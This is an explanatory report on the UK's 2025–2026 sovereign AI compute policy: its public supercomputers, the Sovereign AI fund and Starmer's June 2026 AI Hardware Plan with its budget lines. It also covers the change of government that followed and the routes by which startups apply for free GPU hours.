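# The UK's sovereign compute strategy for AI startups, June 2026

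## What computing did the UK state offer AI firms before June 2026?

Sovereign compute is computing power that a country can count on and has some control over, though people disagree about how much control is needed. On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, announced a strategy to develop it for British AI startups, with about £400 million to buy specialist AI chips and more free time on public supercomputers. By the spring of 2026 the state was already funding two AI supercomputers, had set a target for adding far more capacity, and ran a venture fund that could give startups computing time as well as money.

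### Compute and the GPU hour

"Compute" means processing power. It comes from chips housed in data centres and accessed through software, according to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The chips used for AI are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires a vast number of simple calculations done at the same time, and AI models need much the same kind of calculation.

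A firm that builds an AI model needs compute first to train it and then to run it. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs are good enough. A big training run can occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips need to sit close together on very fast connections because they constantly exchange results. Running the finished model on new data to produce answers is called inference. A single answer takes little computing, but the work continues for as long as the product has users, and it divides easily among many separate machines. In the roadmap, the government therefore planned to keep dedicated supercomputers for training and to rent ordinary cloud computing for much of the inference. It expected inference to make up most of the country's total demand.

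Training is usually the harder bill for a young company to pay, because it falls due before there is a product to sell. Startups also compete with the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, which by the UK government's figures planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. A startup with a few million pounds from its first investors can rent a modest number of chips or find somebody to lend it more. The state has its own reason to lend them, because access to compute affects where founders choose to locate as well as what they can build, as Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund, argued in *Investment beyond the cash* (2026).

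Britain allocates public compute in GPU hours, each of which is one chip used for one hour. The largest award open to a startup in spring 2026 was 1 million GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 chips day and night for about six weeks.

The unit measures time rather than work done, and a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that when the consultancy Technopolis estimated national demand for the government, it converted everything into hours on one reference chip, Nvidia's H100. Awards to startups are not converted this way, so the value of an award depends partly on which machine the startup uses.

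### The public machines

That machine belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded group of AI supercomputers. The government set it up to relieve what its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* calls an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI research. The UK government (2026) confirmed in January that researchers, startups, and small and medium-sized companies use it free of charge.

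The first system was Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, which opened in 2023 with 1,024 Intel GPUs (Data Centre GPU Max 1550). Intel announced it as a joint effort with Dell, the university and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research.

Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025, is much bigger. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor. The American computer maker HPE supplied the system, and the University of Bristol runs it at the city's National Composites Centre. It cost £225 million, according to the university's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. All its chips running together would provide a startup's 1 million GPU hours in just under eight days.

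For whole machines the government uses a different measure, the AI exaFLOPS. One AI exaFLOPS is a quintillion (1 followed by 18 zeros) calculations per second, done at the lower precision that AI models tolerate, so the figures are far higher than the speeds in general supercomputer rankings. Public AI capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS between 2024 and 2025, according to the infographic for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update. The arrival of Isambard-AI explains the increase.

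It also gave British researchers a machine that ranked highly by international standards, at least for a while. A worldwide survey of November 2025 placed Isambard-AI 11th and Dawn 92nd. A year later, Salmon notes, they had fallen to 15th and 117th because other machines had opened. A public supercomputer starts losing ground to newer machines as soon as it is switched on, and any promise about capacity in 2030 has to be read with that in mind.

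A newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, has since replaced Dawn in AIRR. In January 2026 the government put £36 million into a sixfold increase in Cambridge's capacity, using MI355X chips from the American firm AMD. Cambridge launched Zenith, built with AMD and Dell, in June 2026, and Cambridge University Hospitals describes it as Dawn's replacement. It is a separate machine, though reports in January, such as ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers, is about to get a huge performance boost*, had described the investment as an upgrade to Dawn. The government's guidance of 4 June still listed Dawn, but the current access page, the UK government's *AI Research Resource*, names only Isambard-AI and Zenith. On 11 June BeBeez (2026) carried a trade-press report that Zenith's exact specification had not been published, so nobody outside the project could then work out how many GPU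 hours it added.

AIRR has now run on chips from three rival makers, and software tuned for one maker's chips usually needs some rewriting to run well on another's. This has affected the startups with the largest awards less than it might have, because the University of Bristol says their hours are on Isambard-AI.

Until 2026, AIRR was used mostly by academics. London Economics, a consultancy the government hired to evaluate the first phase, found that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. It judged the set-up a success and called the speed of the work "remarkable" for government infrastructure. Companies could also apply, but the original design reserved no capacity for them.

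### The twentyfold target

The policy that changed this began with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the new Labour government. Ministers accepted them in January 2025. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response included a commitment to expand the country's "sovereign compute capacity" at least twentyfold by 2030.

The government's Compute Roadmap, published in July 2025 on the day Isambard-AI came fully online, defined the twentyfold increase in AIRR's capacity as growth from 21 exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420. The government could have chosen a lower baseline, because Isambard-AI was not yet in full service when ministers accepted Clifford's recommendation. Twenty times the 2024 capacity would have been only 40 exaFLOPS, and Isambard-AI alone had already taken the country halfway there. However, chips improve every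 year, so twenty times the capacity does not require twenty times the chips or twenty times the money.

The roadmap came with up to £2 billion. More than £1 billion of that was for AIRR, and up to £750 million was for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, a general scientific machine due in 2027 that companies would also be able to use. Most of the AIRR money comes late, with about £250 million in the first phase and about £750 million from 2027 onwards, and annual spending passes £300 million in 2029. So when Starmer spoke in June 2026, most of the expansion he was building on was still only planned. Part of the expansion will be cloud capacity rather than supercomputers. The government had earmarked up to £250 million for this by January 2026, according to the one-year progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and in May Sovereign AI told founders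 to expect it as cloud credits later in the year.

For startups, the roadmap's rules on who gets computing capacity may matter more than the total amount. The government conceded that public systems were routinely oversubscribed and that newcomers, especially companies, found access "unclear, inconsistent, and often closed". Operators had tried to keep the machines busy without looking closely at what they were used for. Under the new principle of "inclusivity, but not equality", anyone could apply, but a few ambitious projects would get large amounts of capacity instead of many projects getting small amounts.

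Two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, also got guaranteed capacity. The Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Unit would be able to pass its share on to companies it chose to sponsor. The roadmap gave no figure for either share.

The UK government was even vaguer about what it would offer firms that make chips. It promised to reserve part of AIRR for novel hardware and to let British chip designers test their products on public machines, hoping that successful designs would go on to large commercial data centres. It named no sum for buying the chips, so a chip startup could expect a place to prove that its product worked but had no assurance that the state would buy it afterwards.

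### Sovereign AI

The Sovereign AI Unit began in 2025 as a small team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with up to £500 million and a broad brief. Its early projects had little in common. It put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium creating a public dataset for drug discovery, and signed partnerships with the American AI developer Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere. It also awarded some supercomputer time, including to MACE, a Cambridge model of materials, according to TechRound.

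Startups got their own share of AIRR in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the access at around £20 million a year, and other reports put it at about a tenth of AIRR's capacity. Neither number appears in the government's fullest statement on the scheme, the April press release that launched the fund. There, the government said only that Sovereign AI would allocate compute "worth tens of millions of pounds" over the year, which could mean £20 million or two or three times as much. Starmer promised in June to double the startups' share, so how much compute he promised is also uncertain.

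Before March, small companies could already get free time on AIRR through open routes that offered up to 20,000 GPU hours for early product development. The March awards were new in that they were up to fifty times larger and an investor was choosing who got them. Digital Watch also described the machines as "previously reserved for frontier research", which overstates the change.

Sovereign AI launched in full on 16 April 2026 at the London self-driving company Wayve. In the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers described it as "acting like a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it". The government announced one share purchase, in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chip work together, and six awards of supercomputer time. Companies that took investment would also get visa decisions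 within a working day and ten free visas for research staff.

Sovereign AI's chair is James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. He said at the launch that the fund would back companies it considered national priorities, "on commercial terms". Its investments were generally between £5 million and £10 million, mostly in seed and Series A rounds (the first two formal rounds of a startup's fundraising), according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). The fund's own website advertises a wider range of £1 million to £10 million, for companies at any stage from pre-seed to later growth.

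Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for it, but they do not pick its investments. The money goes through British Technology Investments, a government-owned company whose board has delegated individual decisions, up to a fixed limit, to an investment committee. The committee is chaired by the managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, a civil servant whom officials chose from more than 60 candidates without ministers taking part, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*.

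Sovereign AI buys part of a company, whereas a grant pays for a project and gives the state no share of any profit. The state gains along with the other shareholders if the company does well, and loses its investment if the company fails. Decision-makers are supposed to ask what a private investor would ask, and also whether the country needs the company.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because Sovereign AI also gives grants. Its separate programme for datasets and automated laboratories could reach £160 million over four years, subject to approval, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* notice. The supercomputer awards fall between the two models. A startup pays nothing for its GPU hours and gives up no shares to get them, so the award resembles a grant in kind. But the fund agreed a right of first refusal with some of the first six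 recipients, which gives it the first chance to invest when the company next raises money. The UK government presented this as a way for the public to capture some of the value that its computers help create. It is a fairly weak way to do so, because the right is worth something only if the company prospers, and the fund must still pay for its shares.

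## What did Starmer announce on 8 June 2026, and does it still stand?

Starmer opened London Tech Week, an annual industry conference, by announcing "a new strategy" to develop sovereign compute capability. He resigned two weeks later, and his successor broke up the department in charge of the strategy. Most of the commitments have survived so far. By early December the new government had awarded the first chip contracts, worth £146.8 million, months later than Starmer's ministers had planned. It still aimed to open the first part of a new AI supercomputer in early 2028.

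### The speech and the document behind it

In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) promised to buy specialist AI chips worth about £400 million, which he called a "generational opportunity" for some of the country's most promising startups. He said the government would expand its testbed for AI computing systems into a "national capability" and support British startups through a "multi-billion pound infrastructure programme". Compute took up only a few lines of the speech, and in the published text he did not mention the supercomputer that would house the chips or any extra computing time for startups.

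Starmer mainly had in mind startups that design chips, which want the state as a customer. Firms that build AI models want GPU hours, and they benefit from the chip purchases only once the chips are installed in a public machine that is open to users. The coverage describes both kinds of company as "AI startups", which makes the £400 million sound more useful to model builders than it is.

The strategy Starmer announced is set out in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which DSIT published the same day and which contains everything he promised on compute. There is no separate document called the sovereign compute strategy. Starmer named no document, and the phrase spread through headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*. In her foreword to the plan, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, described it as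 a move to "a more coherent, system-level strategy" for the chip industry.

The testbed is the Scaling Inference Lab. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, set it up with £50 million, and CommonAI runs it. A young chip company can often show that a single chip works but has no way to show that hundreds work together in a complete system, which is what a large customer buys. The lab lets companies build and test such systems on real AI workloads. In the plan, the government added at least £20 million for more companies and larger systems.

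The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme is the government's plan to buy cloud computing for the public sector. The programme is worth billions, but the government reserved none of that money for British chips and promised British hardware firms only "opportunities" to supply the programme.

### Adding up the £1.1 billion

The budget lines in the plan come to £1,118 million, provided that the state-owned British Business Bank invests the full amount it has offered.

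| Budget line | Amount | What it pays for | How much was new in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer for AIRR | £750 million | A machine due in full by 2030, including £400 million of specialised chips | A new project, probably paid for from money promised in 2025 |
| Innovation | £120 million | Grants, prototypes and research for chip firms, including at least £20 million for the Scaling Inference Lab | Presented as new |
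| Hardware security | £18 million | Research on chips that are harder to attack | Presented as new |
| Skills | £80 million | Student bursaries, doctoral training and work with schools | £45 million |
| Venture fund | Up to £150 million | Investment in British hardware companies | Presented as new |
| **Total** | **£1,118 million** | | |

The £400 million Starmer announced is therefore part of the £750 million, and counting it separately would inflate the plan's total to more than £1.5 billion. Two-thirds of the plan's money goes on that supercomputer.

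The rest of the total mixes spending with investment. The £150 million is for a fund led by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm whose partners include Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. The bank would own a stake in the fund and hope to make a profit. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the plan, says the offer was still subject to due diligence and legal negotiations.

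All of the £1.1 billion is public money, although the government described it as "public and private investment". Any private investment in the Playground fund would be additional. The total also excludes Sovereign AI's £500 million, the cloud programme and loans from the state's export finance agency, though the government's plan lists all three as help for chip companies.

DSIT gave a fuller breakdown of the supercomputer's budget in July, when it invited organisations to offer a site. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the £750 million divides into three parts:

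- £150 million for an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy chips that are not yet on the market if they meet an agreed specification
- £250 million for more specialised hardware, bought later
- £350 million for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure

The last part pays for the general-purpose AI chips that DSIT calls the machine's "spine", as well as the building work, power and cooling. DSIT said it might find additional money for running costs and a quantum computing module, so the system's lifetime cost could be well above £750 million.

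### How much of the money was new?

Of the £400 million Starmer announced in June for buying specialised chips, £300 million was a new commitment. The government had already promised £100 million for an advance market commitment. The plan raised this to £150 million and added the £250 million for later purchases.

The new commitment may not add to the budget, however, because the government was already planning to spend more than £1 billion on AIRR. Starmer had announced an extra £1 billion for AI computing when he opened the same conference a year earlier, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. That month, the science minister told peers that the government had committed £1 billion at the Spending Review to the twentyfold expansion (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

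Ministers did not say in the plan or the press release whether the £750 million comes out of that £1 billion. The phrase "New £750 million" in the press release suggests that it does not, but the rest of the evidence suggests that it does. DSIT wrote in its July notice that the investment would "continue the AIRR expansion programme", and in the plan the government treated the earlier "over £1 billion" as the source of the hardware demand that British firms could now help to meet.

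The amounts are also consistent with the £750 million being part of the "over £1 billion" that the UK government set aside for AIRR in its 2025 roadmap. The other large AIRR purchase is cloud computing, which a September 2025 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, valued at an estimated £250 million including VAT. Together, the two purchases come to £1 billion. If the £750 million had been extra, the funding for AIRR's expansion would have grown to more than £1.75 billion, and ministers would surely have advertised the increase.

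The supercomputer will therefore probably be paid for with money the government had already promised. In that case the plan added at most £333 million in new money: £120 million for innovation, £18 million for security, £45 million for skills and up to £150 million for the venture fund. For startups that want computing time, the June plan did more to settle what kind of machine the state would buy than to increase how much it would spend.

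The skills money is easier to trace. It consists of £48 million for an expanded semiconductor programme, £12 million for a doctoral training centre in chip design and £20 million to support 500 more PhD students. The centre and the PhD support make up £32 million of the £45 million that the government called new, leaving £13 million for expanding the existing programme. Most of that programme's money goes to work such as undergraduate bursaries, which will rise from 300 to 500 a year by 2027–28.

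### Two supercomputers at the same price

The government is also spending up to £750 million on a different supercomputer, in Edinburgh. The two projects are easy to confuse because both are national machines that the government has promised will be among the most powerful available, and ministers have often announced them together. In April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government was investing up to £2 billion in public computing until 2030, a figure that covered both the Edinburgh machine and AIRR.

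| | New AIRR supercomputer | Edinburgh supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Official description | Heterogeneous AI supercomputer | Next National Supercomputing Service |
| Main purpose | AI, especially running trained models | High-precision modelling and simulation |
| Budget | £750 million, inside the AI Hardware Plan | Up to £750 million, outside the plan |
| Led by | DSIT, now BIST | UK Research and Innovation, with the University of Edinburgh |
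| Site | DSIT was still seeking one in July 2026 | Edinburgh, where building is under way |
| Planned opening | First part in early 2028, full service in 2029–30 | 2027 |

The difference in purpose affects the hardware. A climate model repeatedly calculates the state of the atmosphere from its previous result, so small rounding errors can build up. Scientists therefore need chips that are fast at very precise arithmetic. AI models tolerate much less precise arithmetic, which lets chip designers get more calculations out of the same silicon and electricity. "Heterogeneous" means that the AIRR machine will combine several kinds of chip and give each the work it does best. DSIT expects the machine to run models for large numbers of queries and for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

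The Edinburgh supercomputer is funded separately from the £1.1 billion hardware plan. The chancellor confirmed the Edinburgh money in June 2025, a year before the plan existed, and in its June 2026 press release the government described the project as "in addition to" the £1.1 billion. The Edinburgh machine will replace ARCHER2, the general scientific supercomputer now running at the university.

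The Edinburgh machine has a site and a building, but the government has been slow to invite bids for the computer itself. UKRI (2025) told suppliers in October 2025 that it would do so soon, and in June 2026 the government was still promising the same. Construction has moved faster. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, signed the beam that completed the building's frame, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre.

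The Edinburgh project also shows that a change of government can put a supercomputer in doubt. Salmon recounts that Labour and the previous government argued at length over whether anyone had allocated money for it.

### Double the computing time for startups

The most immediately useful promise for firms that build AI models came in the press release, where ministers said they were doubling the AIRR computing available to firms backed by Sovereign AI. It did not appear in Starmer's speech or the plan's budget lines. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) made the same announcement and reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours in total.

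Neither announcement gave the size of the increase in GPU hours, and the government does not appear to have published it since. Ministers also gave no starting figure, budget or date by which the doubling would take effect. Without the starting figure or the size of the increase, nobody outside the government can check whether it has kept the promise.

The government did not say whether the extra hours would come from other AIRR users or from capacity it was about to add. The more slowly new capacity arrives, the more the doubling for startups has to come out of other users' time. Zenith, the new Cambridge machine, opened in the same month as the announcement, but the cloud service was further off. The procurement notice gave an estimated contract start date of March 2026, yet in late July DSIT was still describing the service as something to come. London Economics' evaluation of AIRR found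 early signs that demand was running up against the system's capacity, and linked them in particular to the new awards through Sovereign AI.

### From Starmer to Burnham

Starmer resigned on 22 June. Officials carried on with the supercomputer in the weeks before his successor took over, and on 17 July opened the search for a host site, as BTW Media reported. Three days later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, also from Labour, reshuffled the government. Kendall, who had launched the plan, left office (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Jones (2026) reported the same day, in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, that Jonathan Reynolds had become business secretary, with science added to the job.

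Burnham divided DSIT's work among several departments, although headlines such as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) presented the change as a merger with the Department for Business and Trade. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to the enlarged business department, BIST, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The culture department took over telecoms and online safety.

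The Cabinet Office's account of the changes did not mention AIRR or the hardware plan, so it became clear which department was responsible for them only from what departments did next. BIST published the evaluation of AIRR in November. The Cabinet Office has led the announcements of Sovereign AI's investments, usually together with the business department. The fund that awards computing time to startups and the policy for the machines they use now appear to have different lead departments. Both were previously in DSIT. There is no evidence yet that this has slowed any awards, but the doubling needs the two departments to cooperate.

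The handover was untidy at first. When officials updated the host-site notice on 29 July, more than a week after the reshuffle, they still left the final choice of site to the secretary of state for DSIT, a department that Burnham was dismantling. But they kept the £750 million budget and both opening dates, the first good sign that the new government meant to build the machine. Organisations had until 10 August to reply.

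DSIT stated that the notice was not a call for competition or a promise to award any funding, and that the department could change or abandon the process at any time. It might then invite a shortlist of organisations to a formal selection. The winner will need to provide up to 10 megawatts of power by early 2028 and 20 to 30 megawatts in total by 2029–30, so a late decision on the site could delay the machine even if the chips arrive on time.

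Sovereign AI kept investing in chip companies after the reshuffle. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced one investment on 3 August, two weeks later. In November the fund invested in another chip designer, Fractile, alongside the British Business Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Narayan, who had been a junior minister in DSIT before the change, also stayed on as AI minister under Burnham.

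### What the new government has delivered

Ministers gave the clearest confirmation on 6 December, when they announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Reynolds presented the purchase as part of a drive to "reindustrialise Britain" (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026), whereas Starmer had presented it as a way to make the country sovereign in computing. The policy is the same, but the new government puts more weight on jobs and expects the contracts to create more than 450.

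In June the government said it would award the contracts "this summer", but it awarded them late. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that they came in £3.2 million below the £150 million budget and that officials did not explain the difference. The first part of the supercomputer is still officially due to open in early 2028, so the delay leaves the companies less time to finish and deliver their products. The £250 million for later chip purchases is meant for the second part.

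Progress on the smaller budget lines is harder to measure. The government said in December that it had delivered more than £300 million of support for AI hardware since June, according to EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026). Besides the chip contracts, it cited £35 million in research calls for more energy-efficient hardware, £9.8 million for the AIRR Foundry, a facility at Durham University, and up to £25 million in Amazon cloud credits for British chip designers. Together with the chip contracts, these come to about £217 million, and the government did not itemise the rest. The £300 million also appears to include existing programmes and private investment as well as new spending, so it is not directly comparable with the £1.1 billion.

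Some of the June promises reappeared in that list in recognisable form. The government said it would raise its support for the Scaling Inference Lab to £25 million, slightly above the minimum in the plan, although ARIA still listed £20 million from BIST. A Secure Hardware Lab will receive part of the £18 million for security. A £3 million skills programme for schools is due to start in January 2027 and aims to reach at least 30,000 pupils.

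EconoTimes's account of the list mentions neither the doubling of computing time for startups nor the Playground fund, to which the British Business Bank had offered up to £150 million subject to legal checks.

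## How does a startup get time on the public supercomputers?

In December 2026 a startup can apply for free time on Isambard-AI or Zenith through two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. The larger award is 20,000 GPU hours. Awards of 50,000 hours or more came through separate calls, which have all closed. A startup can therefore get enough computing to test an idea within about two weeks, but it must wait for a new call to train a large model.

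| Route | Size of award | Time to use it | Who decides | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | 3 months | UKRI and BIST staff, partly at random | About a month | Open |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours | 3 months | UKRI and BIST staff | Two weeks at most | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours | 6 months | Fellow applicants, then UKRI and department staff | Fixed deadline | Closed in January 2026 |
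| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | 6 or 12 months | Fellow applicants, then UKRI and BIST staff | Earliest start 38 days after the deadline | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Not stated | Sovereign AI | No stated timetable | Initial round closed |
| Cloud pilot | Credits of up to £400,000 | Not stated | BIST | Set-up due the month after the deadline | Closed in July 2026 |

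Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) values the fund's first 3 million or so GPU hours at about £14 million, a little under £5 an hour. At that rate, a Rapid Access award is worth roughly £90,000, and the largest cloud award would buy about 86,000 hours, although commercial prices vary a good deal.

### A Rapid Access application

Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized companies developing an AI product. A company applies through the AIRRPortal, the website UKRI uses for AIRR applications. It fills in an online form, chooses one of the two machines and uploads supporting documents.

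A member of a joint UKRI and BIST team then reviews the application. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* calls this a "light touch review". The reviewer checks whether the project is within AIRR's scope, whether access would add value to it, and whether the compliance information raises any concerns. The team aims to review applications every week and to give successful companies access within two weeks of applying. The process is fast partly because projects do not have to compete with each other.

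UKRI sends the winning company an offer letter with the terms. After the company completes an equality monitoring form, it receives a link to its project. It accepts the terms by logging in and using the machine.

The company then has three months to use its hours. It can ask for a start date up to a month after it applies, but it cannot postpone the start once UKRI has made the award. UKRI considers extensions only in exceptional circumstances. A company that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for a top-up of 50%, or 10,000 hours, if enough time remains and the subsidy rules still allow it.

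A startup could use 20,000 GPU hours to run about nine GPUs continuously for three months or 400 GPUs for about two days. That is enough to test software or train a small model, but not to train a large one.

Gateway offers half as many hours and takes about twice as long. UKRI awards Gateway hours every two weeks, and the amount available depends on how busy the machines are. Staff sort the applications into three tiers and start with the top one, where people who have never used AIRR get priority. If there are too many good applications, staff choose among them partly at random. Some applications in the middle tier may also get hours. Unsuccessful applicants have to apply again to be considered later.

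A small company developing a product should therefore normally choose Rapid Access. Gateway is more useful to academics and companies too big for Rapid Access.

Salmon reports that the vast majority of AIRR users in London Economics' survey said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. But the survey covered people who had already got access, so it is weak evidence of how rejected applicants fare.

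### How the larger calls choose

The most recent large call open to companies closed on 17 July 2026. In the *AI open access call* (2026), UKRI and the government offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for scientific work in fields such as medical research, materials and fusion energy. That would cover five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. Startups could also apply with early-stage AI products, which the Innovator route had previously covered with a budget of 2 million hours.

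Both calls used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Each applicant receives up to five rival proposals and has three or four weeks to review them, according to the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026). Reviewers give each proposal one to five stars and should write at least 250 words of comments. They may not use generative AI to write the comments, which the applicant receives unedited.

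To discourage applicants from marking down their rivals, organisers divide the applicants into pools, and nobody reviews proposals from their own pool. Each pool has its own share of the budget, so giving a proposal a low score does not improve the reviewer's own ranking. UKRI also rejects the application of anyone who submits reviews late or gives consistently poor scores without good reason.

UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. It gives hours to the top tier first, choosing partly at random if there are not enough for every proposal. Some middle-tier proposals may then get hours, again partly at random, until the budget runs out, and bottom-tier proposals get none. A proposal must pass a quality threshold to enter any draw, and the UKRI and BIST team makes the final decision.

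Random selection is defensible because five reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but are much less reliable at ranking two strong ones. Still, a startup may write an excellent proposal, spend days reviewing other people's and then lose by chance. It also has to show its plans to other applicants. The rules require reviewers to keep proposals confidential, and organisers try to avoid obvious conflicts of interest, but a company with a valuable technical secret may prefer to leave it out of its proposal.

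Experience with GPUs helps in these calls. In the July call, previous GPU use was part of one of the four criteria, and applicants also had to show that their research could not progress without more computing. UKRI was stricter about experience in the Innovator route, where it expected applicants to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award first (*Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*). For anyone who had not, the first month would be a trial, and UKRI would withhold the full award until the project had proved feasible, for example by using at least 10,000 hours.

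More large calls are likely. An earlier one, *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*, offered between 200,000 and 1 million hours, and the government described it as the first of a series. But the government does not appear to have announced a date for the next call, which makes it hard for a startup to plan a big training run around public computing.

### The cloud pilot

In July the government also piloted giving companies credits to spend with commercial cloud providers. Small and medium-sized companies could apply from 17 to 24 July. The government planned to choose about 20 projects and give each up to £400,000, for a total of up to £8 million.

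Under the rules in the *Cloud access call* (2026), officials score each application in four categories:

- national benefit, meaning how the project helps the UK's strategic position
- impact, meaning whether it could lead to a breakthrough in AI research
- additionality, meaning what difference the public support would make
- deliverability, meaning whether the team and the project are ready

They then choose the highest-scoring projects, while making sure the winners come from a range of sectors and types of company.

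If too many companies applied, officials would filter the applications on national benefit and deliverability alone, then hold a ballot among those that passed. An outstanding project would then have the same chance as one that had only just passed the filter, whereas top-tier proposals keep their advantage in the peer-reviewed calls. Eligible companies that lost the ballot would go on a reserve list and might get an offer in a future round. Officials updated the guidance in September but did not say how many companies had applied or whether they had held a ballot.

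The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, distributes the credits and can lend its software engineers to projects. Applicants could name a preferred cloud provider, but only the winners would learn which providers were available.

### How Sovereign AI decides, and whether it has reopened

Sovereign AI has published its criteria but has said little about how it applies them. It considers four things: the company's strategic relevance to the UK, its path to growth, the quality and ambition of its technology, and whether it really needs a lot of computing. It also lists six areas of interest:

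- efficient computing
- new kinds of AI model
- health and life sciences
- scientific discovery
- trust and assurance
- systems with both civilian and military uses

The UK government said in April that the first six companies were chosen through an "open and competitive call". They were working on biology, coding agents, simulated worlds and cheaper inference, among other things. Their awards averaged a little over 500,000 GPU hours, about half the maximum. One of the six, the London coding company Cosine, received 500,000, according to IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026).

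The fund does not appear to have published the weight of each criterion, the scores of successful companies or the names of the people who decide on compute. An applicant therefore knows what to write about but cannot judge its chances. In a peer-reviewed call it would at least receive written comments from reviewers.

The fund has also been confusing about whether companies can still apply. In April the government said it would assess applications on a rolling basis, and the Bristol supercomputer's website listed applications as open (Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by Sovereign AI*). By September the fund's own page (Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*) included both a statement that applications were open and a statement that the "round is officially closed". By late November Sovereign AI had removed the invitation to apply for compute and changed the other line to "Initial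 round now closed".

The November wording indicates that the round had closed, and there is no sign that it has reopened. The word "initial" suggests that the fund plans another round, but it has given no date. The fund also removed the figure of 1 million hours per startup from the page, so the next round may have a different limit.

When the open call reopens, companies may have to choose between it and the Sovereign AI fund. In the July call, the government said it would not consider small and medium-sized companies through both. The open call suits a company whose main strength is its science. The fund suits one that wants an investor as well as computing, and it may also reimburse visa costs for researchers whom its compute recipients hire from abroad.

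### Limits on using an award

A startup has to use its GPU hours on the government's timetable. In the July call, UKRI said it would set usage quotas over the life of each project, to share the machine fairly and make demand predictable. A company with a 12-month award therefore cannot count on saving all its hours for one large run at the end. UKRI also refuses requests to delay the start significantly, so a company that wins an award before it has hired its engineers or prepared its data will waste some of its hours.

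Unused hours are lost when a project ends, according to *How Isambard works*, a guide by BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the supercomputer. BriCS cannot extend a project or add hours, and refers these requests to the body that made the award.

The state can also interrupt a startup's work. In both the Innovator route and the July call, UKRI and the department reserved the right to pause a project so that "high priority projects and urgent national requirements" could use the machines. They promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but did not offer compensation. Under this wording, officials could pause a startup's project for another they considered more important, even without an emergency. UKRI does not mention this right in its notices for the two smaller routes. On any route, however, Bristol's administrators can suspend or cancel jobs to protect the service,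 according to BriCS's *Resource management*.

Users submit each piece of work as a job, which waits in a queue until enough chips are free and scheduling software starts it. BriCS's *Job scheduling* sets a limit of 24 hours per job, partly to give other users a turn and partly to let staff install security updates. Training often takes longer than that, so developers have to save the model regularly and resume in a new job. Users who need quick results while fixing a program can run jobs of up to 16 chips in a small reserved pool, but each hour there uses an hour and a half of their allocation.

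### From a test award to a large one

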